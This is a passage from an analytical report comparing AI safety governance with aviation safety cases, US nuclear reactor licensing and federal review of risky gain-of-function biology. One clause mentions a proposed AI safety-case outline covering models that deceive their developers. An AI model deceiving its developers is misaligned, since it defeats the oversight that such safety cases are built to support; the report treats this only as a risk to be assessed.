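| Aviation | National and EU authorities, guided by international standards | The aircraft meets design rules and limits, such as fewer than one critical system failure in a billion flight hours |

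In each industry, public authorities decide what is acceptable and companies have to prove they comply. Behrens and Özcan call AI an "inversion" of this, because AI companies set their own thresholds and governments tested only the models that companies let them test. Lawmakers have become more involved since 2024, but they still let developers choose most of the methods.

The comparison is fair about who decides, but it overstates how firm some of the numbers are. It describes American limits on core damage and large releases as requirements, whereas the NRC's history presents them as goals and guidelines. The comparison also cannot show that public thresholds made these industries safe, because Behrens and Özcan chose industries with well-developed systems. Their own examples include a failure of such a system, in which two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300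 people, after Boeing had withheld critical information about an automated flight control from regulators and pilots.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the stronger claim that developers have no legitimate authority to set these thresholds. They write mainly about military AI, but much of their reasoning applies more widely. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis and who thought that in a democracy, technologists should estimate a risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it. When a company decides that a model is safe enough, it is deciding how much risk of death other people should bear for a product it profits from. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that companies promise to avoid "catastrophe" without saying how large or how likely a catastrophe they mean.

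One reply is that companies know the most about their models, and that there would have been no thresholds if they had waited for governments. That is a good reason to let companies propose thresholds, but a poor reason to give them the final decision. The American safety goals are a useful precedent, since experts drafted the numbers and a public commission revised and adopted them. Public bodies can have conflicts of interest too, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it approved the breeder reactor on Lake Erie. The best body to make the final decision would be a public one with no duty to promote the technology and enough expertise to question the companies' estimates.

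### When the safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. The executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how people assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and did not disclose this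 when it handed over its work. The hot pipe was among these hazards, and the Ministry's team later classed it as "Tolerable".

An independent adviser did not help. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had that role and approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases, and listed twelve of them in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Consultants wrote long documents in obscure language about aircraft they might never have seen, and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that people had followed the procedure, without assessing the argument itself. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in its safety case, and few knew it existed.

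Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short, and involve front-line staff. He also suggested the name "risk cases", so that writers would not start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry and other authorities later considered risk cases and rejected them. The other reforms probably matter more than the name. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, although most people who use them think they work.

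### Do AI safety cases repeat these mistakes?

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. The developer tests a finished model, finds no unacceptable danger, and argues that the model is therefore safe. Aircraft engineers test engines, but they also rely on hundreds of earlier design decisions that made failure less likely. An AI developer could likewise explain what dangerous material it removed from the training data and how it will respond to problems after release.

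They also found claims with evidence attached but no argument connecting the two. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. In the biological weapons example, this would be like leaving out the second sub-claim and concluding from a low test score alone that the model is safe. A reviewer would then not see the most doubtful step. If developers write safety cases only to confirm a decision they have already made, the result could be what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety".

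These criticisms are mostly right, but some of the earlier work deserves more credit. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss the whole life of a system, and that other researchers have included steps taken during development. AI developers also have good reason to rely more on final tests than aircraft engineers do, because they cannot predict a model's capabilities from its design. Feakins and colleagues' own outline covers biological and other weapons as well as models that deceive their developers, and includes controls during development, at release and afterwards. It is more complete, but they have not applied it to a real model, so it is unclear how much stronger the resulting argument would be.

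A more serious objection, raised by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that writing a safety case encourages people to look for reasons to call a system safe. The Nimrod case supports this objection. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that safety engineers already have a remedy in "defeaters", which are stated reasons why a claim might be false. For the second sub-claim about biological weapons, a defeater might be that a beginner could photograph a failed experiment and ask the model what went wrong, which written tests would not cover. The developer would have to answer with evidence, add a test or weaken the claim.

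Defeaters are much less useful if the developer writes all of them, since it can choose objections it knows how to answer. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York whom Haddon-Cave cites, warned that challenging a safety case takes different skills from building one, and that the skills for challenging one are often missing. Independent reviewers should therefore write their own defeaters, and the developer should pay them the same whatever they conclude. As QinetiQ's failure shows, reviewers also need to prove they have done the work. They could do this by giving the person who makes the final decision a list of their objections, the developer's answers, and the objections that remain open.

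## How does nuclear licensing make safety analysis a condition of operating?

A list of open objections protects the public only if someone who reads it can stop the project. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can do this because a company may not build or run a power reactor without its permission. To get permission, the company has to produce the safety analysis, pay for most of the review, and show that the plant would be safe. The NRC does not give permission if the evidence leaves it in doubt.

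### One reactor, two decisions

TerraPower is building a 345-megawatt reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, that uses liquid sodium as a coolant. Most commercial reactors use ordinary water and are called light-water reactors. The Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) describes TerraPower's reactor as the first commercial power reactor of another type to get an NRC construction permit.

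TerraPower applied for the permit in March 2024. The main document in such an application is a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the site, the early design, the accidents that could happen and how the plant would withstand them. The company can leave some questions open if it explains what research will answer them before construction ends.

NRC staff first check whether an application is complete enough to review. The NRC accepted TerraPower's application for review in May 2024. It can still deny an application later for lack of information. In January 2022 it denied one from Oklo, a start-up planning a small reactor in Idaho, because Oklo had not provided enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. Oklo was free to apply again.

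The staff then question the applicant and write their own safety evaluation, which they finished for Kemmerer in December 2025. Outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards separately reviewed the new features of the design. In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) overrode this committee's doubts about the breeder reactor on Lake Erie. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the committee to publish its reports. The committee still cannot veto a project, but the commissioners can no longer ignore its doubts without the public knowing.

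The law also requires a public hearing before a construction permit is issued, even if nobody objects. At the hearing, the commissioners question the staff about whether their review was adequate. If people who live nearby challenge a specific part of the application, a separate hearing is held by a licensing board, usually made up of a lawyer and two technical experts, which can rule against the company. Utility Dive reports that the Commission used a streamlined version of the mandatory hearing for Kemmerer. The staff issued the permit on 9 March 2026, two years after the application.

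TerraPower may now build the plant but not run it. It plans to apply for an operating licence in 2027 or early 2028, according to WyoFile, and must submit a final safety analysis report on the finished design. NRC official Bowen explained in Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) that the agency will then want to know how the plant's systems affect each other and what operators will do when something goes wrong. Designers had neglected both questions before Three Mile Island. The advisory committee will review the plant again, but this time there will be a hearing only if someone with a stake in the outcome asks for one.

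| Stage | Who can refuse | What happens to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Application arrives | NRC staff | The company fills the gaps and applies again |
| Construction permit | A licensing board or the commissioners | Nuclear construction cannot start |
| Operating licence | A licensing board or the commissioners | A finished plant cannot load fuel |
| Operation | The NRC, by order | The plant shuts down until the company fixes the problem |

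Refusals at the third stage are rare but possible. In January 1984 a licensing board refused to license the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it did not trust the contractors' quality checks. The owner got its licence later that year, after more inspections and another hearing.

A nuclear plant must keep meeting the terms of its licence to keep operating, and inspectors stay after it opens. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Enforcement depends on inspectors finding out what goes on at a plant. Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* reports that a new inspection programme, which the NRC approved in March 2026, would cut direct inspection hours at American plants by 38 per cent.

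### When should the regulator decide?

The two-step process lets a company start building before finishing the design, but by the time the regulator makes its final decision, the company has spent most of the money. A labour union sued the AEC over the Lake Erie reactor on these grounds. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit because the agency still had to make a full safety finding before the plant could run. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would favour the applicant over the public.

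A late decision is also expensive for the company. Suppose it borrows at 8 per cent and has spent $200 million when it applies for a construction permit. A year's delay then costs it $16 million in interest. If it has spent $5 billion when it applies for an operating licence, the same delay costs $400 million.

In 1989 the NRC introduced the combined licence, which authorises construction and operation together. A company applying for one needs a nearly complete design at the start, and the licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. The NRC checks the results before the company loads fuel. Opponents can still argue that the plant has failed those tests, but they mostly cannot challenge the design again. The combined licence suits investors and copies of a familiar reactor. It is less suitable for a new design, because the company has to commit to details before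 it has learned anything from building the reactor, and may need the NRC's approval to change them later.

Britain divides the decision into more parts. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation grants a site licence with 36 standard conditions, under which it can set hold points that the company may not pass without the regulator's consent. At each hold point, the company has to show that its safety case covers the next stage. Hold points might come before the company pours the first safety-related concrete, receives fuel or first starts the reactor. Hinkley Point C, in Somerset, got its site licence in 2012, but the company still needed consent before pouring the first safety-related concrete in 2017.

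Hold points suit an unfamiliar technology because the regulator can demand more evidence as it becomes available, and an early refusal wastes less money than a late one. But investors face several regulatory decisions instead of one or two, and the regulator needs enough skilled staff to make each one promptly.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

Licensing offers little protection if the regulator wants the project approved. The AEC's commissioners oversaw both the staff who reviewed reactors and the division that developed them. That division also controlled much of the money for safety research, and in the late 1960s it gave breeder reactors priority over safety questions about the water-cooled plants that utilities were already ordering.

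One of those questions was whether emergency cooling would work. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam carried much of the emergency water out through the broken pipe before the water could cool the model core. The tests were too crude to show that a full-sized reactor would behave the same way, but they cast doubt on calculations the AEC had relied on to license plants. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own experts questioned whether its new cooling rules were strict enough. Critics could now argue that the agency had neglected safety research because of its interest in promoting reactors.

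The 1973 oil crisis gave politicians another reason to break up the AEC, because President Nixon wanted a single agency to develop new sources of energy. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and moved its development work to a new agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Its licensing work went to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

The split stopped the regulator from running the programme it judged, but the NRC is still exposed to politics because presidents appoint its commissioners and Congress sets its budget. In January 2025, the NRC also changed its mission statement to recognise a role in enabling nuclear technology. That role is much weaker than the AEC's duty to promote the technology, but it moves the NRC closer to that duty.

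### Unfamiliar designs under the old rules

The older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52 of the federal code, assume a light-water reactor. A designer using another coolant has to request an exemption from each rule that does not fit. For example, a large pipe break, which is central to the design basis accident for water reactors, matters less in a sodium reactor because sodium stays liquid near normal pressure and does not burst out as steam. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and rules written for water reactors contain little guidance on those hazards. Reviewers can therefore spend effort on minor hazards because the rules require it, while the review of major ones depends on the staff's initiative.

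The old rules also rely on the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails. Designers usually meet it by adding a backup. NRC staff once told the advisory committee that an applicant could not replace this analysis with a probability assessment, although such an assessment could help to justify leaving a particular failure out of the analysis.

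The criterion can favour the less reliable of two systems. If the two identical backup pumps each fail once in 100 demands, and a tenth of those failures disable both, the pair fails about once in 925 demands and meets the criterion. A single pump that fails once in 10,000 demands is about eleven times more reliable but does not meet it.

The single pump's figure is much harder to support with evidence, though. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, 100 times as many as for either pump in the pair. The single pump also has no backup if that estimate is wrong. The criterion is crude, but it makes safety depend less on figures that nobody can check, which is especially useful for a new design.

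### Part 53

Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. Those rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 as an optional alternative to the older ones. The NRC (2026) said that applicants would no longer need exemptions from requirements based on light-water reactors.

Risk analysis is central to an application under Part 53. *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements*, which the government publishes online in the eCFR, requires a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination of the two. The company must use this analysis to help choose which accidents to study, decide which equipment matters most for safety, and check that the plant has enough layers of protection. It must also update the analysis at least every five years, which should help to catch changes that have made it out of date.

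Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that Part 53 drops the single-failure criterion. Companies must instead use reliability analysis, layers of protection and monitoring to show that the whole design is safe. This gives them more freedom but requires more analysis. Alongside probabilistic analysis, the rule still requires companies to analyse design basis accidents with cautious assumptions and without counting on equipment outside the safety-related class.

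For other accidents, the eCFR text requires risk measures that meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC, but that provision gives no number. A fixed limit on core melting would make little sense for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid, so some flexibility is necessary. But if each company negotiates its own measure, outsiders will find it harder to compare two reactors or notice that the standard has weakened.

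Licensing can also proceed in stages. A company can get a standard design approved and rely on that approval in later applications, so the second plant does not have to repeat the first one's review. Orrick adds that a company may load fuel at the factory and transport the reactor to its site. Loading fuel on site has traditionally marked the change from construction to operation, so regulators will have to check some things at the factory that they used to check at the plant.

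Part 53 also changes the siting rules. Regulators traditionally preferred sites with few people nearby, but a company may now propose a more populated site if it assesses the risk to society and compares the benefits. This could correct a weakness in the NRC's safety goals, whose numerical objectives don't account for how many people live nearby. It could also put reactors near cities based on a very small estimated probability of an accident, and the first reactors of a new type will have no operating record to support that estimate.

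The NRC used a risk argument to remove a fixed requirement on aircraft crashes from Part 53. The draft rule would have made designers limit the radioactive release if a large airliner hit the plant. In its reply to public comments, the NRC (2026) said it had deleted this requirement because better airport security and stronger cockpit doors had made such attacks much less likely, and because companies would already be studying a wide range of severe events. It concluded that a separate aircraft study was not worth its cost. That may be right, but the agency had never put a figure on the safety benefit, so its conclusion rests on judgement as much as the original requirement did.

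### Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with proposals due within nine months and final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. It also set a target of 18 months for decisions on new reactors.

The NRC did not finish in time. In March 2026 its officials still expected to meet the deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). The largest proposal, a 553-page revision of reactor licensing, came out only in July (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). By September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, was telling Reuters that the work would run well into 2027 (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

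Several smaller changes were further along by December:

- A rule from 22 October lets companies support an application with test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has sponsored. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.
- A rule from 30 October aims to settle most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months.
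- A rule that the NRC announced on 12 November limits the advisory committee to important safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) puts its start at 75 days after publication, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments.

The October rule on test data is sensible as long as the NRC independently checks the data, because tests are better evidence than calculations. But the Department of Energy promotes the reactors it sponsors, so the NRC has to avoid bringing back part of the conflict between promoting and regulating reactors that Congress removed in 1974. Narrowing the advisory committee's work is reasonable for the tenth copy of a reactor, but someone has to decide in advance which designs are novel. Before 1966, hardly anyone thought that larger versions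 of familiar reactors raised a new safety problem.

### Is licensing the reason so few reactors get built?

Supporters of faster licensing make a good case that the old system was slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its application for design approval. Only three new power reactors started up in the United States between 1997 and 2025. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* attributes persistent delay to the poor fit between old rules and new designs.

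Delay can also cause deaths if people burn fossil fuels in the meantime. In 2007 the economist Anil Markandya and the epidemiologist Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from European power stations caused about 24 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and three for gas. A plant the size of Kemmerer would produce about 2.7 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, a year's delay would lead to about 65 deaths if coal filled the gap and eight if gas did. Modern American fossil-fuel plants are cleaner, so the true numbers are probably lower, but a regulator that counts only the risks of approving a reactor leaves these deaths out.

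Licensing accounted for only a small part of the delays and added cost at Vogtle, in Georgia, where two of those three reactors stand. The company applied for a combined licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, more than 11 years after the licence was issued, and their cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. The builders had started with an unfinished design and struggled with badly made components, and their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017.

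Many companies that got a licence never finished a plant. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors, and only the two at Vogtle are running. The owners of two reactors in South Carolina abandoned construction in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Most of the others never started serious construction, largely because natural gas was cheap and demand for electricity was flat. NuScale won approval for its design, but its first customers cancelled in 2023 after the expected price of power rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

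These cases do not show that regulation is blameless, because safety rules also affect construction costs. After Three Mile Island, for example, the NRC required changes to plants that were already half built. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase.

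The likely savings from quicker reviews look modest by comparison. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC expects Part 53 to save $152 million to $203 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of Vogtle's two reactors. Kemmerer received its permit 22 months after the formal review began, so an 18-month review would have saved four months on a project that should finish in 2030. Rules that let companies build the same design repeatedly could save much more, because repetition can reduce the cost of engineering and construction as well as review.

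Opponents of the rewrite worry most about a deadline's effect on the review. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf (2025) argue that governments are using AI data centres' demand for electricity to justify weaker safety thresholds and less independent review. They also object to plans for language models to write licensing documents. Engineers often discover faults while working through the analysis, so a company that generates the documents automatically could submit a complete application without understanding its own plant. Haddon-Cave saw the same danger in paper safety cases.

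Murphy also reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, believes the orders have compromised the NRC's political independence, partly because the agency must now submit changes in regulation to the White House for approval. Nieh disagrees, saying the NRC still makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it. But in June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner, who said he had been given no cause. Commissioners who can lose their jobs this way have a reason to avoid refusing a licence that the administration wants granted, even if nobody interferes with that particular decision.

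Congress could reduce the conflict between speed and care by giving the NRC more staff. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) describes six bills that a House committee approved unanimously in September, on subjects including staffing, hearings, independent technical review and transparency. More reviewers could examine several parts of an application at once, which would save time without skipping any questions. They would help less where the missing evidence must come from experiments, since a new fuel may need years of irradiation before anyone knows how it behaves.

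## How does review of dual-use biology decide which experiments go ahead?

The United States has no general licence for dangerous biology like the one it requires for reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes oversight as a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance. The government's main power over an experiment is to refuse to fund it.

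Dual-use research produces results that could be used for good or harm. Much of biology loosely fits that description, so any review system needs a trigger, a feature that marks an experiment for special attention. American policy has changed its trigger several times since 1974, usually after an experiment or accident showed that the old one worked badly.

### Asilomar and the funding guidelines

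In July 1974 eleven American biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group feared that bacteria might acquire new toxins, antibiotic resistance, or genes from tumour-causing viruses. Researchers largely complied with the request.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could restart. They had no accidents to learn from, so they estimated each type of experiment's hazard from what they knew about the organisms and matched containment to the estimate. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes needed little more than ordinary care. Riskier work needed restricted rooms, safety cabinets and host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.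 The participants thought a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens, should wait because no available containment was good enough.

The weakened bacteria were a particularly good precaution, because they could still protect the public if someone made a mistake. But the scheme mainly addressed how to do experiments safely. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, and few participants asked whether some knowledge might be dangerous in itself.

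The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the scheme into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experiments went ahead without harm. NIH still applies the guidelines as a condition of its awards (NIH, 2026). Companies that took no federal money have had to follow them only where another authority required it, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1977 for every laboratory in the city.

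### The bird flu experiments

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's team introduced a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it could spread without their help. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could evolve this ability in nature and which mutations health officials should watch for.

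Such work became known as gain-of-function research, because it gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Both teams worked under high containment, so reviewers applying Asilomar's question would have found little to object to. Critics objected to the existence of the virus and to the publication of instructions for making it. A US advisory board first wanted the journals to omit the methods, then supported publication of revised papers in 2012. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that researchers voluntarily halted work on the virus and resumed in January 2013.

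The teams had already made the viruses, so the dispute came too late to prevent an accident. In March 2012 the government introduced an earlier check on the research it funded. The check applied to any experiment, whatever the technique, that used one of 15 listed agents and could have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily.

### How likely is an escape?

Government laboratories had several safety failures in 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it also sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. In October the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted.

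Supporters and critics of the research needed an estimate of the danger, and had very little data. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby started from four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of high-containment work in the United States. That is roughly 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. They put the chance that one infected worker would start a wide outbreak at 5 to 60 per cent:

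0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

A laboratory working on a highly transmissible flu virus would therefore have a chance of about one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 of causing a pandemic each year. Multiplying by the possible death toll gave 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The infection rate was based on only four infections, so by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two and a half times the observed one.

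Fouchier replied in 2015 that an infection from his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. He had lowered his estimate to account for precautions such as vaccinated staff, protective equipment and quarantine. His laboratory may well have been much safer than average, but it is hard to believe that it was more than three million times safer. His estimate has the same weakness as General Electric's estimate for a failed reactor shutdown, because one careless day or one undetected infection could defeat several precautions at once. I would start from Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and lower it for a good laboratory, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

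NIH commissioned a fuller study from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which published *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* in 2016. To assess accidents, Gryphon's analysts traced the ways a virus could leave a laboratory, such as an infected worker, contaminated clothing or a failed filter, and combined the probabilities of the events along each route. They then modelled whether an infection would die out locally and, if not, how far it would spread. They did this for both modified and unmodified viruses and compared the results.

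Hardly anyone had measured how often laboratory workers spill a sample or fail to notice a torn glove. Gryphon borrowed some error rates from other industries and concluded that too little was known about human error in biology laboratories to predict how often accidents would infect someone. Its main results were therefore ratios, such as how many times more dangerous a modified virus would be than the natural one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had likewise fallen back from absolute figures to comparisons in 1979.

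Greater transmissibility was among the changes that raised the risk most, and a simple model shows why. In one standard version, where each infected person infects R others on average, an outbreak that begins with one person always dies out if R is below 1 and takes off with probability 1 − 1/R if R is higher. An experiment that raised R from 0.9 to 1.5 would increase the chance of a lasting outbreak from zero to one in three, while one that doubled the death rate would only double the deaths.

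Some absolute figures circulated anyway. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie derived from the study an annual chance of 0.002 to 0.1 per cent that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a pandemic. The top of that range is 50 times the bottom, which reflects how little anyone knew about the risk.

Critics had good reasons to find the study unsatisfying. A funder cannot decide whether to approve an experiment from a ratio alone, because a tenfold increase matters much more if the natural virus is already dangerous. Gryphon also described the benefits mostly in words, so nobody could subtract the risks from them. Biosafety Now's *New USG DURC policy*, a newsletter from campaigners for stricter control, cites the uncertainties that remained after more than 1,000 pages as a problem for later rules, under which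 individual researchers write a risk-benefit analysis of their own work. If a professional team could not estimate the risk of an accident, a biologist filling in a grant application is unlikely to do better.

### Three projects in five years

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the pause with a new framework in December 2017. A departmental panel would now review a project before NIH funded it if researchers could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that was likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease, and that had been made more transmissible or more virulent. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms control specialists, called the framework's principles reasonable but wanted a more rigorous review.

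The panel had reviewed only three projects by early 2023. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) complains that the panel approved almost everything it reviewed and never examined the coronavirus experiments that NIH had helped fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH answered that those experiments fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that the bat viruses involved could infect people.

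The panel may have done only three reviews because very few experiments were dangerous enough to qualify, or because NIH rarely sent experiments to it. Outsiders could not tell which, because the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else would review it.

A policy issued in May 2024 dealt with part of this problem. It combined the separate rules for dual-use research and enhanced pathogens and extended them to many more agents and types of experiment. COGR, an association of research universities, warned of substantial new burdens. The rules were still narrower than an earlier proposal, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Lipsitch gave the final rules an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the New York Times, marking them down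 because the government would not publish details of the research it evaluated.

The 2024 policy never took full effect. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before universities had to comply. The order called for a suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the policy was replaced. The replacement was due within 120 days but took more than 14 months.

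### What the 2026 policy bans

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released eight days later, forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

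1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or a vaccine's effectiveness against it
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
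7. producing or reconstructing an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The experiment must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, or serious losses to farming.

These outcomes closely match the seven effects in the 2012 rules. The main changes are that the new policy has no list of agents and that meeting the definition now leads to a ban instead of a review. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of research. Dropping the list closes a gap, since a list cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet. But the new definition is harder to apply than a list, which a researcher can check in a minute, because competent biologists may disagree about the consequences of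 an experiment.

Fouchier's ferret experiment would be easy to classify, because it sought to make a virus that could cause a pandemic more transmissible. Making tuberculosis bacteria resistant to an antibiotic, which researchers do to learn how drugs work, is much harder to classify. It plainly produces the third outcome, but it is banned only if the resistant strain could also seriously harm society. That depends on which drug the strain resists, how well it spreads and what other treatments remain.

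A second category covers "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce one of the outcomes and cause serious harm but does not clearly do so. The government may fund this research after an outside review confirms that it is not the banned kind. The definitions cover outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", and exclude those that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no number for either "non-trivial" or "substantial", although the difference can decide whether an experiment is eligible for review or banned.

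### How a proposal moves through review

Every researcher who applies for federal life sciences funding must first state in writing whether the work meets either definition. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the project. A separate official at the institution certifies that the application is truthful.

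If an agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and committee prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan has to change the experiment so that it will not become dangerous gain-of-function research, and cannot rely only on better locks and filters.

The agency then sends these documents to a single government-wide review body. Its members are officials and specialists in fields such as microbiology, medicine, law enforcement and ethics. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where feasible, or within 30 for an urgent project related to a declared emergency or national security. It must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations, which partly addresses Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 policy.

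虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, relays NIH director Jay Bhattacharya's claim that funders will no longer be able to assess their own work. The claim is mostly fair, because agencies must send the review body both positive and negative statements about potentially dangerous proposals and so cannot withhold a doubtful one. But the body only makes recommendations, and the agency still makes the final funding decision.

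The process relies heavily on researchers' own statements that their work does not qualify. The review body may audit up to 25 per cent of these statements each year. Even if it audited that many at random, it would have a 75 per cent chance of missing any given wrong statement. The policy sets no minimum, and a small body might audit far fewer. With a hypothetical 10,000 statements a year, auditing 25 per cent would mean reading 2,500.

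Severe penalties partly make up for this. An institution or researcher who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. Each award must also state that compliance is material to the government's payments, which makes it easier to sue over a false statement under the False Claims Act and recover three times the loss. A researcher whose work unexpectedly starts to resemble banned research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise the change can itself lead to penalties, so honest mistakes could be punished as well as concealment.

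### What is in force

The funding ban is now government policy, and the suspension that began in 2025 is still in effect. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the suspension will end only when agencies have issued their own guidance and the review body exists. Until then, projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused and cannot use the new route to approval.

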